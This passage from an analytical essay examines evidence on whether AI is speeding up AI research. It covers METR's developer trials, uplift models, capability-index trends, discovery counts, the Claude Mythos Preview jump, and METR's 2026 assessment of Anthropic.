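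Another option is to attach real consequences to survey answers. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR puts little weight on this, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's productivity. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that participants lose access for a month, and asking employers what compensation they would want.

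### What the randomised trials found

A trial can show how wrong such beliefs are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks that averaged two hours each. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Because the developers chose the tasks beforehand, extra features or longer code could not make AI look more productive.

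When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, an uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the study's design, predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

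The measured slowdown is now out of date. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't apply to other settings or to future models, and the developers in the study knew their code unusually well. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is more relevant today than the slowdown, because companies still rely on self-reports. Nobody knows whether that gap is still as large, and experience with the tools may have made people better at judging the effect.

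METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase for the original developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

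Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

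For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to half an hour but makes no difference to the other six. The total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer leaves two of the four faster tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 19%. If he leaves out all four, it is zero, although AI helps him as much as before.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound and a poor guide to the real effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a speed-up on submitted tasks of 6% overall and 12% where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The largest speed-up for any developer was 25%. These results make very large gains on submitted tasks unlikely, but nobody can calculate the effect on tasks that developers never submitted.

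Timing tasks has also become difficult, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the agent's task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is now unreliable, though METR believes recent models speed developers up materially.

Other designs have their own problems. Randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop people from picking tasks, but those most attached to AI would be even less likely to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would solve both problems but make the study less realistic. METR has also tried to do without a control group. Its researcher Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the speedup.

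### From eight times the code to an uplift of two

Companies have output data on all their staff, including those who would never join a trial. The best-known figure is Anthropic's eightfold rise in code merged per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate what this rise implies for research. Kwa (2026) argues that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably more than a factor of two, though some of his colleagues disagree with the note.

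His simplest model treats research as a product of code and everything else, weighted by the time that each took before AI. If code output rises by a factor *M*, coding used to take a share β of the time, and nothing else changes, then

uplift = *M*^β

When *M* is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. But more code may be worth little without more of the other work, so Kwa varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. The table gives his results for an eightfold rise in code.

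| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers will shift their time to other work. They would then produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, they will spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise. The balance is nearly perfect by coincidence, because it occurs when output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

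The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses one half because that was roughly the median value that the people he asked found reasonable, but he admits substantial uncertainty. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, the simple model gives an uplift of 2, and if they spent a quarter, it gives 1.7.

Kwa's estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 when he uses a middle value of 1.83 and also allows for unimportant code. He doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output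 per person was 2.5 times its old level.

His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood's guess.

On the other hand, all these calculations assume that AI helps only with code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 seems possible, but we can't tell from the eightfold rise alone whether 2.5 or 1.6 is right. Anthropic could narrow the range by checking how its researchers divided their time before AI and how much of the new code they still use.

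### From code to finished software

Anthropic's eightfold rise compares output before and after, with no control group. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show how much difference one can make. They studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.)

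By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He et al. attributed only a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after comparing developers with their own past output and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with use, which may partly explain why short studies find so little gain. The method could also understate AI's effect, because if better models helped everyone in the same month, it would treat part of that effect as a general trend.

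The number of pull requests tripled, and the median one grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of reviewers rose by only half, which left each with twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but counting undone changes wouldn't reveal code that works now and will be hard to maintain later.

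The study ends at the pull request, so it doesn't show whether customers got more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows their estimates for each type of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

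| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The new apps might be poor, or people might need time to discover them.

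These figures fit poorly with the square-root rule, which would predict an uplift of about 4.2 from a 17-fold rise in lines of code. Releases rose only 1.3-fold. The comparison is rough, since one release can contain much more than another, and occasional programmers had larger percentage gains than very active ones. AI companies also write mostly internal code that they never release and can use as soon as it works. Still, Kwa's model is consistent with an elasticity as low as 0.25 only if AI has made coding at Anthropic more than two hundred times as fast. More likely, the elasticity is higher inside an AI company, or much of the extra code there isn't very valuable.

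### From uplift to AI progress

Even a true uplift speeds up research by less than its full amount if the company has no extra chips for experiments. Redwood assumes that researchers who work four times as fast would make research go four times as fast only if compute quadrupled as well. Its formula for the pace of AI research and development is

research speed-up = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

A fourfold uplift with no extra compute makes research about 2.1 times as fast. Redwood then estimates that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third. Faster researchers don't by themselves provide chips for larger runs, so only the algorithmic part speeds up, and overall AI progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the same calculation to several of the estimates above, with compute unchanged.

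| Uplift | Speed-up of research | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simple model) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on uplift, and across that range a fourfold uplift makes AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic appears to use a much more conservative conversion, writing that AI would double the pace of overall progress only if uplift were roughly ten times what it observed. If it observed a fourfold uplift, doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold uplift, compared with 5.3-fold under Redwood's formula. Redwood suspects that Anthropic may be using the survey as a loose indicator rather than a literal measure of uplift, but no one can confirm this unless Anthropic publishes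 its model.

Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. By Redwood's formula, that growth makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even without help from AI. His uplift of 2.83 would therefore speed up research about as much as 14 months of compute growth.

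## Detecting a change in the pace of AI progress

If AI's help with research speeds up AI progress, outsiders can look for the change in test results from released models, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. They need a scale that can compare models released over several years, and enough models to tell a faster trend from one good release.

### One scale for many benchmarks

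No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. A test that is hard enough for the models of 2026 would give nearly every model of 2022 a score of zero. A capability index solves this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the expected score is

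score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope of score against ability is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Suppose an old model and a new one have never taken the same test. The old model scores 50% on an easy test, and the new one scores 88% on a hard test. A third model took both, and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, going from 50% to 88% takes two units of ability. The third model is therefore two units above the old one, and the new model is two units above the third, so the new model is four units above the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test and the old one 12% on the hard test.

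Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no data on dates or compute, yet the abilities of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. The fit is weakest for new benchmarks on which few models do well, because the data contain little information about how hard those benchmarks are.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which company seems to be ahead and how fast it seems to be improving. Even splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight in the index.

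### What a point is worth

Ability has no natural scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. To give the points some meaning, it relates them to results on particular tests. The table uses its data for two of these tests, a mock contest for strong high-school students and a much harder set of mathematics problems.

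| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME (contest) | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 140 | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

The first ten ECI points raised the contest score by 70 percentage points, but the next ten raised it by only 10. On FrontierMath, the second step was slightly larger than the first. Neither step would show up on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, because GPT-4 already scored 92% on it with an ECI of about 126. The steps are equal only in that each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor.

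Equal steps on the scale may not bring equal gains in usefulness for research. Going from 155 to 160 might let agents finish experiments that earlier models always abandoned, and so matter far more to a laboratory than going from 125 to 130. Treating a rise from 8 points a year to 15 as an acceleration assumes that a point near 150 is worth as much as a point near 120. A differently shaped formula could stretch the top of the scale and turn a straight line into a curve, or do the reverse.

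Comparing the index with a different measure helps a little. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, and Ho and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two measures. But both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they could be distorted in the same way.

### The public record

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. An acceleration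 is therefore likely, but its size and date are much less certain.

The pace has been roughly steady since then. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its list runs to about the end of August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, Naam's time horizon estimate implies a score of roughly 167 to 170 when converted back with the five-point rule. Rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would give 165 by then, so Astra is somewhat above the trend.

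In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted the performance of later models. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. These curves give nearly the same past values but very different forecasts, since the most extreme of the eight goes to infinity at a finite date.

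The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. However, the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

Epoch links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI's help with research can't have contributed much, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost a year later, did not clearly make engineers faster. The best-documented acceleration in AI progress therefore came mostly from people inventing a better method, so an alarm for recursive self-improvement based on the index alone would have been false.

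### Algorithmic efficiency

Capability scores rise with better methods and with more compute. AI researchers would mainly find better methods, so algorithmic efficiency is closer than raw capability to what research automation would change. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues separate the two influences:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is the compute used to train the model, *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family use the same methods and data but differ in size. They then used *k* to calculate *b* for other models and see how fast it rose. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, so the compute needed falls about sixfold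 a year.

The result depends heavily on *k*. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Across all three families, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

Other studies measure different kinds of efficiency gain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process, including later stages. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold for runs at the frontier. The cost of matching GPT-2, a very small model, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, can make the small model look more efficient than it is if the estimate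 leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models where they can identify them.

If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a sixfold yearly gain would become a 36-fold gain, which is still within the range that Ho and colleagues give for the past. The capability index would rise only about 1.5 times as fast, because they attribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year to better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency would show the change more clearly, but outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models since 2024. A company knows how much compute it used and could apply the same method to each of its models.

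Compute is also the main rival explanation when capability speeds up. Because capability depends on the logarithm of compute, steady growth in compute produces a straight line on the index, however fast the growth. Compute bends the line upwards only if it starts growing faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If 2.7 times as much compute adds 6.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, going from threefold to fourfold yearly growth in training compute would add only about two points a year.

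### Have discoveries sped up?

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and AI. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush plotted public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers expect some mistakes remain.

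Cybersecurity showed the sharpest change. The table gives the number of security flaws disclosed in four well-known software projects or product ranges.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36, by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, by 11 August | 1.3% |

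Explicit credits to AI account for very little of the rise in flaws found at Microsoft. People who used AI to find flaws may not have said so, or the rise may have other causes, such as more people searching. It is also unclear how much the newly found flaws matter. The security company Vulncheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so exploited flaws may later show a similar rise.

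The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv almost doubled between January and July 2026. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper had not increased, and that output per author had grown mostly because papers had more authors.

Lists of old problems are a better guide, because nobody can add easy problems to them afterwards. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and mathematicians solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In about eight months after his December 2025 revision, two more were solved and a third was half solved. AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the half solution. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in eight months would be about one in eight, so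 this is only weak evidence of an acceleration.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series on algorithms, the area most relevant to recursive self-improvement. AI set the latest acknowledged record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier records had brought similar gains. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one of its changes, which made the program 0.6% faster, is credited to a language model. Progress in the contest to speed up language-model training became more regular after September 2025, but METR could attribute only five contributions to AI.

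Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle and suggest several explanations. People may be spending much more on finding security flaws, AI may be better suited to that work, or the records may be more complete. Companies also have good reason to keep efficiency gains secret, though they do announce some. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made text generation over 15% more efficient. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models. The flat public record is therefore decent evidence that AI hasn't transformed open work on algorithms, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside companies.

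### How soon a doubling would show

If the frontier has been rising by 15 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 30, it moves 1.25 points further above the old trend line each month. Individual models scatter around any trend. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points (an illustrative figure), a model will be 4 or more points above the line, or two standard deviations, by chance only about 2% of the time. The frontier would be 4 points above the old line after 3.2 months.

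Smaller changes take much longer to show:

| New pace relative to the old | Extra points per month | Months until the gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1.5 times | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| 2 times | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 4 times | 3.75 | 1.1 |

The first row shows the pace that Redwood's guess for uplift implies. AI could therefore speed up progress by a fifth for more than a year before an outside observer could tell the change from ordinary scatter.

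Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on simulated data and found that it took a similar time, two to three months, to detect a doubling in the pace of progress when noise was moderate. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence. On the real data, their method estimated a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, just below the twofold threshold they had set.

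### What delays or distorts the signal

Epoch's 17 record-setting models came out about three months apart on average, so if the pace of progress doubled, there might be only one new record by the time a 4-point gap opened. One record isn't enough to tell whether the frontier has jumped once or is now rising faster. With three models spread evenly over three months, the estimate of the new slope would have a standard error of about 11 points a year, so even an estimate of exactly 30 would be compatible with the old pace of 15. Spreading the three models over six months would halve the error, and an estimate of 30 would then rule out the old pace.

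A single unusually large training run can also look like an acceleration. By the 6.5-point figure, a run with twice the expected compute adds about 4.5 points, enough to cross the 4-point mark by itself. The company can't keep repeating that gain unless its compute keeps growing faster than expected.

Choosing the start date after seeing the data can easily make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. On Epoch's list, the frontier rose from 155.1 to 161.7 between December 2025 and late April 2026, a rate of 18 points a year. Over the next four months it gained less than one point. An analyst who measured from December to April would have reported that progress was speeding up, while one who started in April would have reported a plateau. Checking every new model for a score above the trend can also suggest an acceleration that isn't there. Even if ten models all follow the old trend,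 there is about a one in five chance that at least one will score 4 points above it.

The scores are also uncertain and can change. Fable 5's 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the current pace. According to the website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points.

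Release dates add another delay. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders learn about any acceleration three months late. A change in that delay can also look like an acceleration. A company that cuts the wait between finishing and releasing its models from six months to three gains almost 4 points on the public trend without speeding up its research. More frequent releases can have a similar effect, so Epoch also ran its April analysis on values interpolated between releases.

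Some analysts also use revenue as a sign of the pace, but changes in each company's share of the total can distort it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total, even if neither company sped up.

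### Mythos Preview

All of these problems arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's progress had followed a straight line until then, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Todd estimates that the model represented about six months of progress in those two months.

Anthropic published two estimates of the change in slope. If the new trend began with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The large difference comes from moving the start by one model, and both estimates depend heavily on Mythos Preview.

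Naam converted Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview to Epoch's public scale and got a score of about 161, which is close to the industry's trend. Todd thinks even that is slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the two charts use the same data about Mythos Preview. They seem to disagree because Anthropic's chart compares the model with the company's own earlier models, while the industry's chart compares it with the best models from any company. Opus 4.5 had been about three points behind the best model of its day, and Opus 4.6 about one point behind. When a company catches up with its rivals, the jump appears only on its own chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

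Todd considers four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, a general improvement in agents' skills that would lead to even faster progress, and AI's help with Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Training a model five times as large on the same data takes five times the compute, which would add about 10 points based on the 6.5-point figure. That would be more than enough to explain the 6-point rise from Opus 4.6.

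AI's help would matter most for recursive self-improvement, but it is the explanation with the least support. Todd sides with Redwood's low estimate of uplift and thinks the uplift is too small to explain the jump. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't check that finding.

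One of the tests Todd named in advance was whether Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon would reach about six hours. By Naam's accounts, METR measured three or four hours, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. That is less than six hours, but an increase of that size would normally take six to eight months at one doubling every four months, so the jump in agents' coding ability was probably real.

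Another test was whether the next big releases would also score above the trend. At 30 points a year, Anthropic would have gone from 161 in April to about 166 by early June and 170 by late July. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July. On Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview looks like a jump rather than the start of a trend twice as fast. METR, using Anthropic's own index in November, put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Todd's best guess is that this index gives more weight to coding and agentic work.

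## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models or count its chips, and employees' reports of their own productivity are unreliable. METR tried to overcome these problems by examining Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest attempt so far to combine test scores, company records and staff opinion.

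METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the use of AI in research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no serious bottleneck likely to stop it over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can partly check the estimated speedup, but they mostly have to trust METR on the other two conclusions.

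### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes METR at length, reproduces its summary of the data it saw:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in different areas, headcount, and spending on running AI agents
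- lines of code, pull requests and surveys of uplift by team
- internal documents on research that AI had contributed autonomously
- records of which employees were behind which advances

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects, agreed in advance, but left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share with METR at all.

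Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR relied on Anthropic's own test scores. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. An outside team would probably have struggled to understand the records without them, but their role also gave Anthropic some influence over what METR looked at.

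### A pace of 1.9 times the old one

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. According to METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

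The estimate includes three generations of unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

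These extra models matter because the public ones alone allow a less dramatic reading, in which progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and its pace was the same before and after. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading but grants that it was valid until METR added the internal models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways and reached an intermediate view, that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 25.

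dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which suggests that each is another version of the same underlying model. If so, they provide less independent evidence of a new trend than the number of points on the graph would suggest.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
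| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Lorica reports a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and at 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. METR's team also did not fully agree on its overall judgement, which draws partly on evidence that is not public.

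The result also depends on what counts as the normal pace. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's typical pace were 20 points a year, the same 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45. The figure of 1.4 with other companies' models also suggests a smaller acceleration. Anthropic has clearly sped up compared with its own past, but the change looks smaller compared with the industry's.

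### Ruling out compute

METR's case for crediting AI starts from the premise that progress shouldn't speed up by itself. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR argues that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The case then depends on identifying that input.

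METR, which had Anthropic's own figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders lack those figures, but a rough calculation supports METR. The new pace exceeds the old one by about 14 points a year. If 2.7 times as much compute adds 6.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for Epoch's index, compute alone would explain the difference only if its yearly growth factor had become about eight times as large. For example, a company that used to quadruple its training compute every year would now have to multiply it by more than 30 every year.

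A single very large model is harder for outsiders to rule out as the explanation. Todd's reasoning about the size of Mythos Preview implies that compute added about 10 points, most of the extra 14 points. But that would be a one-off gain, and Anthropic's later models have stayed well above its old trend. METR's compute records should also have shown whether the company had departed from its usual rate of scaling.

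Excluding training compute still leaves several possible causes. Anthropic might have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or adopted a better training method, or AI might have done more of the research. METR saw data on headcount and on spending for AI agents, but readers can't see how it weighed the causes.

### The 80% estimate

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The published evidence for this is largely the compute finding and what Anthropic's staff told METR. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, mainly by assisting researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment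 and has not seen the full version. Readers therefore cannot reconstruct the judgement behind the 80% estimate.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because it applies only to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and other causes for 0.18. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same 80% means that AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

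This helps reconcile METR's assessment with Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was comparing its current pace with what it would be today without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares it with Anthropic's past pace. Progress can therefore be 1.9 times as fast as it used to be while AI contributes a factor of only 1.6. METR still disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

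### Twelve times as productive

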